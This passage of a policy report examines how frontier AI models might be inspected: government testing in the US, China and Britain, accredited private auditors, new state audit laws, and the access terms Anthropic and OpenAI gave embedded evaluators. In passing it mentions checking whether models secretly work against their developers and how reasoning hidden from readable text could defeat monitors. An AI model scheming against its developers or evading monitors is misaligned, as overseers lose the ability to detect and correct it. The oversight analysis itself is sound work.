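Trump could veto any of these bills, and he said in September that existing law was enough. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in November. They would therefore need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The roundup also reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, which is unlikely to make those votes easier to win. Incident reporting has a better chance of becoming law. California may act sooner than Congress, and CalMatters' *Newsom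 touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the state's plans for its own shutdown power and licences for auditors.

At least one developer wants tougher rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block unsafe models and would put independent evaluators inside companies.

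### What Chinese authorities inspect

China already requires a check before the public can use a model, a requirement Congress is still debating, although Chinese officials check for different things. The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet. Under the government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), the provider of a service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect the provider, which must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. The Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology help enforce the rules.

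A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, and commercial or personal rights. Under the standard, providers should also watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for any of these.

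The 2023 measures exclude research and any model that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover a Chinese developer's test environment about as little as the EU's rules cover an American one. The Chinese government can get access to a Chinese company when it wants to, but it publishes so little about what it finds that foreigners can't tell whether it looks for the dangers that worry them.

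Foreign inspectors can examine many Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because the developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such a model and test it with white-box access, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. But inspectors can do this only after release, when no government can recall the model.

### The models that Britain could not test

American developers mostly keep their model weights private, so a foreign institute needs their cooperation. In September 2026, Britain found that it also needed Washington's. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete added that AISI still saw some of the most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

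A probable explanation came on 24 September. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* cites a Politico story that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this its policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

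The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leading evaluator for the world. British officials played the matter down. The companies had to either let down AISI or risk annoying the White House, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic apparently complied, and said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

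The American reason had some merit. A model that finds flaws in software can find them in government systems, and each additional tester adds a place from which the model or its results could leak. The executive order had also put the American government ahead of "other trusted partners" in the queue. But British systems have flaws too, and AISI could not warn anyone what Mythos 5.1 might do to those systems while selected American organisations were already using it.

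The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced it the next day. According to NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Almost all the public evidence for the reversal came from the British side, since neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had answered Reuters when the story broke. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

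The request apparently needed no new law or formal order. If Britain had given AISI a legal right to test models before release, the White House could still have blocked the tests, but it would probably have had to issue a binding order. Developers could have challenged that order in court, and other governments would have known about it at once. A legal right therefore makes obstruction harder, even when it cannot guarantee access.

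Britain also had advantages in regaining access that few countries share. It is a close American ally, it has the best-funded institute in the field, and executives and ministers like to meet its king. If Kenya or Brazil had lost access in the same way, their ministers would have had much less to bargain with. The founding agreement of an international authority should therefore set the order of access. It could let the host state test first, for perhaps two weeks, and then let foreign evaluators begin without asking again.

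### Why other governments may doubt the findings

A host government can inspect its own companies better than anyone else, but it also gains from their success. It collects their taxes, buys their products and wants them to beat foreign rivals. According to the November proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Lau and colleagues write that in November 2026 Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, and the board did so. A foreign government would reasonably wonder whether officials who answered to Trump could publish a finding that badly hurt a leading American company.

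The NSA's role gives foreign governments more reason to distrust American inspections. The agency breaks into foreign computers, so it has an obvious use for a model that is good at doing so, and foreign governments cannot tell whether it will report the flaws a model finds or exploit them. China's government has similar interests, and other governments would be just as suspicious of its findings.

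Host governments can be strict with their own companies, however. The American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cost both companies business, and a government has good reason to fear a dangerous model because its own citizens may be the first victims. The greater danger for other countries may be that the host government inspects thoroughly and protects itself but tells them little.

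When one government supervises a company that operates in several countries, the others can bear the consequences if it fails. Something similar happened in banking. Icesave, a savings brand of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki, took deposits from hundreds of thousands of people in Britain and the Netherlands, but the bank's main supervisor was in Iceland. When the bank failed in 2008, the British and Dutch governments had to compensate the savers. Bank supervisors now hold "colleges", in which the authorities from countries where a large bank operates compare their findings. A similar arrangement for AI could give foreign institutes the host government's conclusions and some of its evidence without giving them access to the model, though it would not help much if the host left out the worst results.

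Britain is a more credible inspector of American models than the United States because it has less at stake in their success. Burnham has offered AISI's help in evaluating companies independently and wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But Britain also wants investment from these companies, and after September any government relying on AISI has to consider what Washington will let the institute see.

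### How far joint testing helps

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024 to bring national institutes together. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The nine countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

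Its members test the same model and compare results. They began with an open model from Meta, then tested two other models in ten languages, and in 2025 moved on to agents, checking whether the agents leaked private data, helped with fraud or could hack. The early tests showed that small differences in method could change a model's score. Agreeing on a method helps with legitimacy, because if the institutes' results still differ, one of them has made a mistake or is slanting its findings, and the others can look for the reason.

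These exercises dispel doubts about an institute's honesty only where several institutes can access the same model. CAISI's report on DeepSeek, for example, found the Chinese models less secure than American ones. That finding suited the American government, and the commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. Sceptics don't have to trust CAISI, though, because anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

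Nobody outside can do that with an unreleased American model. The closest thing to a joint inspection of one was in late 2024, when the British and American institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings together. Both tests depended on the companies' consent and the American government's goodwill, and AISI lacked both for Mythos 5.1.

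Joint tests by allies would also do little to convince China. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an American-backed body that would test every frontier model whatever its origin, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that he does not explain how it would make Chinese developers take part. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing may be a better place to start. Each government could test the other country's released models and compare results, which would expose few secrets. American evaluators can already download many of the Chinese models, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China, so the United States would have to give some Chinese evaluators access.

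## Giving the job to accredited private auditors

Governments and investors already rely on private firms for a lot of inspection. Accountants check companies' books, and laboratories check that kettles are safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that private auditors should also do most of the inspection of frontier AI, while governments oversee the auditors. The paper has nearly 50 co-authors, including Bengio and Trager, although they do not all endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the proposal.

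### Private execution under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of a whole company. Auditors would look for misuse of models, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would also cover models used only inside the company, so auditors could examine test environments like those that failed in 2026.

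The main argument for private auditors is that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model. The evidence is mixed, since Britain's AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff while CAISI has struggled to keep a director. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid giving any single institution too much power over AI. This second argument is perhaps the better one in the United States, where the agency leading the government's reviews also hacks foreign computers.

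Proponents of private auditing still want governments to set minimum standards for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the firms, and punish negligent or misleading audits.

Stein and colleagues, by contrast, would reserve the most critical tests for public inspectors and experts appointed by a public body. Like Brundage and colleagues, they want public oversight, do not trust companies to check themselves on serious risks, and would give private firms a large role in auditing governance and security. The two proposals differ mainly over who should run a test that could reveal how to make a weapon. Stein and colleagues have the stronger case there, because a private firm usually lacks the necessary secrets and should not be storing the answers. Brundage and colleagues object to relying primarily on governments, so they could accept public inspectors for a few such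 tests without giving up much of their proposal.

A private auditor would still need to know the result of a weapons test, because it could hardly judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate without knowing how dangerous the model was. The public inspectors could tell a cleared member of the audit team their conclusion without sharing the prompts and answers.

### The four assurance levels

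An audit could be anything from a week of reading documents to a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, so that outsiders can see how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company provides | A particular system seems to have the properties claimed for it, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, as the best of current practice |
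| 2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions, with more claims checked directly | The same, with less room for error or concealment | No |
| 4 | As little as possible on trust | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | No |

Suppose a developer says that it has no model more capable than the one it sells. At level 1, an auditor could test the model on sale and read the company's account of its other work. At level 2, the auditor could also interview engineers and examine records of how the company used its chips. At level 4, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had falsified those records, which would probably require establishing what the chips had computed without relying on the company's logs.

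Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for all frontier developers. They say one of the first audits to reach that level was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research and trials that levels 3 and 4 still need.

They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor approved a model's safeguards in March and the developer retrained the model in April, the approval would end in April. This is a good rule for any inspector, and it rules out annual certificates that stay valid even if the model changes during the year.

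### How accreditation works

Frontier developers already use accredited auditors for some purposes. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. National standards bodies had agreed on the standard through the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Schellman, a private firm, audited Anthropic against the standard. ANAB, an American accreditation body, had assessed Schellman's competence to do so, and accreditation bodies from other countries review ANAB.

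Before accrediting a firm, an accreditation body typically reads its procedures, checks its staff's qualifications and watches its auditors at work with a client. It returns periodically, and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. A firm can often keep auditing without accreditation, though its certificates count for less, whereas a licensing law requires a firm that loses its licence to stop.

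The Anthropic certificate covers how the company manages AI, and does not establish what its models can do. Before accrediting auditors to assess that, an accreditor would have to test whether they can find a dangerous ability, perhaps by giving them a model with a hidden one. It would also have to accredit different skills separately, because a firm could easily be good at auditing a developer's governance and bad at auditing its models. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes audits of a developer's governance, of a model before release, and of the applications built on it, but leaves open who should do them. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for each specialty.

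Under the proposal, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the private auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could revoke a firm's accreditation.

### What California and Illinois have enacted

American states have started to write parts of this system into law. California enacted two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, and Illinois enacted one on 6 July.

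Under the first Californian law, SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating them and its procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. Auditors will be able to lose their designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

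According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified the model that caused the harm. The enacted version treats an audit only as relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to pay for a voluntary audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 2029, anyone must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with Californian law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants give their certifications, standards and methods but sit no examination, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants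 can follow their own profession's rules instead.

AB 1405 also regulates auditors' independence. Auditors may not assess their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text bans this only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating for a job with the company days later.

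Even this modest scheme costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, or half to all of CAISI's annual allocation.

Of the two states, only Illinois requires audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read these on site and take no copies.

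The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, so the auditor need not assess whether the framework's safety thresholds are too high. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state, too, apparently has a right only to a redacted version.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
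|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Who approves the auditor? | A state agency designates it | A state agency registers it, without testing it | Nobody, though the auditor must have demonstrated competence |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer may pay | The developer may pay | The developer hires the auditor and may pay |
| Main date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

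Penalties in Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. The law still has some commercial importance, since lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). But it may not last, because the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its audit rules only if that regime also requires independent audits, but Congress could override the state's law altogether.

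### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

All three laws let the inspected company pay its inspector. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

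Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could revoke their certification, but each factory chose and paid its own. Researchers studied 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat, leaving 240 under the usual rules and randomly assigning 233 to a new system that differed in four ways.

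- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

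The factories also polluted less, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where factories risked those penalties.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how well any one would work alone. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, and the experiment covered 473 factories, whereas there are only about half a dozen developers. But the finding about incentives probably applies to AI audits too. If auditors will misreport a number that an engineer can check the next week, they will probably find it even easier to distort a judgement that nobody can check.

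### Accountants and aircraft

American companies choose their own auditors, but those auditors are subject to public oversight. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million a year, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and restricting the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

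The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, reviews a selection of audits each year. In 34% of the audits it reviewed in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The four largest firms did better, at 20% in 2024. These rates exaggerate the problem across all audits because the inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But financial auditing is a mature profession with licences, detailed standards and a century of practice, so new AI auditors would probably do worse at first.

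We cannot tell from these figures whether the PCAOB has made audits better, since a rising rate could reflect stricter inspectors. But accreditation alone would have left these failures hidden, so somebody has to reopen the files. An auditor of auditors also needs political protection. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, and the provision was dropped only because it broke the Senate's rules for such bills.

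The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had given Boeing responsibility for 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the 737 MAX met safety rules. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of the flight-control software later involved in both 737 MAX crashes, and had judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that at least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this, and found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

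The Boeing case is mainly evidence against self-certification, since Boeing's employees were not outside auditors. But it is also relevant to outside auditors who spend months inside a developer, because they would work to the developer's release schedule and depend on its staff for explanations. They would need to be able to report directly to the public body. That body would need enough engineers of its own to notice when a delegated task had become more dangerous and take it back.

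### Rules for choosing and paying AI auditors

Above all, these cases support the rule that a public body, not the developer, should choose the auditor. A lottery among hundreds of firms is impossible in frontier AI because too few firms are competent to audit it. The public body could still pick at random from the accredited firms that have no conflict of interest, and assign each developer a new auditor every few years.

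Developers should pay a standard fee into a fund, from which the public body pays the auditors. California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on the result, but auditors would still face the main temptation, which is to be lenient so that the developer hires them again next year. The temptation would be unusually strong in frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm that earned all its income in equal shares from three developers could lose a third of it by upsetting one of them.

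A second team should repeat some of the work. If the public body re-examined one audit in five at random, a firm that did three audits a year would have about an even chance of being checked in any year (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). That is a weak deterrent, but there are so few developers that the public body could repeat part of every audit instead. It would have to interpret differences carefully, because a second team that finds a dangerous ability the first team missed may only have been luckier with its prompts. Auditors should keep complete records so that the second team can rerun exactly the same tests before trying its own.

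Finally, the auditor should send its full report to the public body and the company at the same time. Under AB 1405, the company is the only party the auditor has to give its report to, and in Illinois the company redacts the report before the state sees it.

Current practice breaks nearly all of these rules. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and evaluators with more access usually worked under confidential contracts that the developer negotiated case by case. Developers could influence what evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they published. Some developers did not name the evaluators they used. In one respect this is worse than the old system in Gujarat, where auditors had to report to a regulator.

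None of this shows that AI evaluators are dishonest. Many work for non-profits that depend on their reputation. But even an evaluator that refuses all payment needs the company's permission to test the next model, so it has some reason to avoid offending the company. The external auditors promised in the White House Accord will have the same problem if the companies choose them.

To guard against conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The evidence from Gujarat suggests they could be firmer and make rules on how auditors are selected and paid a condition of accreditation from the start.

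Illinois requires audits but has no list of approved auditors. California will have such a list, although it doesn't require audits. Illinois could amend its law so that a state agency picks each developer's auditor from California's list. However, California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois requirement begins, so the first audits will probably take place before the list exists.

### Whether the findings would count abroad

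A private auditor has some advantages over an inspector from a foreign government. Developers are used to showing secrets to outside accountants and security testers, and a firm that sells audits in many countries has a reputation to protect in all of them. But a private auditor is still bound by the laws of its home country. An American auditor must obey American export controls, and it could hardly publish a finding that the US government had classified.

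Shipping shows that governments can rely on foreign private inspectors. Most countries let private classification societies inspect the ships that fly their flags, and ports elsewhere generally accept the certificates. The leading societies include the American Bureau of Shipping and the China Classification Society. Shipowners choose and pay the societies, sometimes with disastrous results. Societies had passed the tankers *Erika* and *Prestige*, which broke up off France in 1999 and Spain in 2002. Ports also send their own inspectors to board ships, detain unsafe ones and record how each society's ships perform.

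The United States insisted on a similar check for Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. For years, the Chinese government did not let the PCAOB properly inspect the firms that audited them. A 2020 American law threatened to ban trading in the companies' shares, and in August 2022 China agreed to give the inspectors access. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed. China gave them more access than it has offered for AI, but it did so because its companies wanted American capital. Chinese AI developers that sell little in the West would have less reason to agree.

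Under mutual recognition, each government would accept reports from auditors that the other had accredited, so developers would not have to repeat the same audit in every market. American and Chinese accreditation bodies already belong to a worldwide arrangement for recognising each other's work. But regulators do not always have to accept the resulting certificates, and recognition between regulators can take a long time. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but only began doing so in 2017, after each had examined how the other's inspectors worked.

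A deal between Europe and the American states would be a sensible first step in AI. SB 813 already requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to allow the reuse of similar reports where practicable. The AI Office could accept an American audit of a company's governance if it could see the auditor's files and repeat some of the work. Developers' choice of auditor would currently make this harder, because the Commission counts a recent contract with an AI provider against outside experts when it appoints them. A firm that OpenAI had paid for an Illinois audit would therefore be at a disadvantage with the Commission. Paying auditors from a public fund would largely solve this problem.

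Mutual recognition between the United States and China is much further off. Friendly regulators may accept a level 2 audit because they mostly worry about a company's mistakes. Rival governments also worry that a company and its host state are colluding to deceive them, so they would need a level 4 audit, which no private auditor can yet provide.

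## Writing the terms of access

Any inspector needs a written right to see evidence, question staff, copy records and publish findings. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms of this kind with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with almost the same access as an employee. The companies chose these evaluators themselves, which weakens the evaluators' independence, but the agreements are probably still the most useful starting points for anyone writing a public inspector's terms, partly because they differ so much.

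### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. But CNA reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

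Anthropic announced its terms the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). There are three tiers of evaluator, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval.

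OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Apollo Research is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a research lab, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, so its job is closer to consultancy than inspection.

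| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms, mostly as Apollo describes them |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff with desks and company computers | Six Apollo staff for four months |
| Information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and records; OpenAI can withhold more for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
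| Staff | Can talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can speak to |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
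| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the evaluations over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's terms are better on most points, but only for METR. SecureBio has worse terms at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI, because SecureBio cannot publish without permission.

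### People and documents

The clause on people should settle who may enter, who can object to them and how long an objector has to do so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can approve the individual members of several of the teams (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI). A developer may legitimately want to keep out someone who is about to join a rival. But it should have to give a reason within a few days, and somebody else should decide whether the reason is good enough. Otherwise it could reject the best evaluators one at a time, as states can with IAEA inspectors.

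A contract that promises inspectors access but not time could easily produce a superficial inspection. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, spread over three visits, or at most 18 person-days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 140 person-days.

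Inspectors need a right to search a company's documents, not only to receive those the company selects. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. The existing documents are probably the most valuable of these, because their authors were not writing for an inspector. Internal messages are better still, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's Slack, where employees discuss their work.

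A company can also abuse a reasonable exclusion. Both sides of a lawsuit may keep legal advice confidential, and Anthropic's exclusion of privileged material follows that principle. But in 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of teaching staff to copy lawyers into ordinary emails to hide them from investigators. Google denied the accusation. To guard against such abuse, courts require a list of the withheld documents, with the date, author and reason for each. An access agreement should require a similar list for every excluded category.

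The right to copy is the most sensitive part of the clause, because a copy can leak. Inspectors could instead leave the copies on the company's premises, in a sealed archive that neither side can open alone. The company would keep its secrets in the building, and inspectors could still show later that somebody had changed a record.

### Models and computing sites

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for access during development, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators therefore need checkpoints (copies of the model that a developer saves during training) and records of what the model did.

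OpenAI is offering METR both, along with its monitoring records, and METR can set its own priorities. But the first assessment covers a single training run, so METR would have no right to examine another run, even if a model misbehaved in it. METR had asked for something closer to an employee's access to code and infrastructure, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

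According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, but it generally tries to share architectural details when an assessment needs them. Withholding the architecture is tolerable for many tests, but it could be a serious problem if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text, because monitors that read the text would miss more. Anthropic should at least have to disclose any change that makes its models harder to monitor, even if it keeps the rest of the design secret.

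An inspector in an office can examine only the training runs that appear in the company's records. Somebody has to check the computing site to find out whether those records are complete. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, or 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs used 2.4 million, the company has to explain the other 600,000. Repairs and idle chips might account for some of them, and power readings would show whether the chips reported as idle were in use.

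The clause on computing sites should let inspectors count chips, read power meters and compare both with the records of computing jobs. A contract with the developer may not be enough, because many developers rent computing from cloud companies. The owner of the building has to sign too, or a law has to require it to let inspectors in.

### Notice and interviews

Resident inspectors need not give notice to inspect what they can already access. Notice matters when they want to visit a new site or open a closed set of records, and the usual compromise of a day or two gives the company time to delete files. A request should therefore require the company to preserve the relevant records immediately, with an automatic log of any changes, and to give inspectors access by a fixed deadline. The company can use the time before the deadline to protect unrelated secrets.

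OpenAI's terms for interviews are the weakest part of its agreements. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report a problem quietly would be foolish to use that channel. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but the company would still know whom they had asked for.

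Apollo also may not publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against employees' mistakes and gossip, but it also gives OpenAI influence over whether Apollo can publish the testimony the company is most likely to dislike. The rule is much less harmful because Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions.

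METR's request for private interviews goes further than arms control usually does. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors question plant staff in the presence of government representatives, who can object to questions they consider irrelevant. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq a right to private interviews. Such a right is of little use if people are afraid to accept, and by 7 March 2003 only ten of the 38 people the inspectors had asked had accepted on the inspectors' terms.

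Inspectors can reduce employees' fear of speaking openly by interviewing many of them. If they talk to 40 employees, chosen partly at random, the company will find it hard to guess who told them about a problem. Employees also need protection against dismissal, and somewhere outside the company to complain if they are dismissed anyway.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by RAND researchers, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but uncertain in their effect. The effectiveness of interviews depends on how well people can lie, and that of whistleblowing depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. They favour narrow programmes in which staff report to inspectors rather than the public. Developers should find these easier to accept, because reporting a violation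 would not expose their other secrets.

### Redaction, publication and appeal

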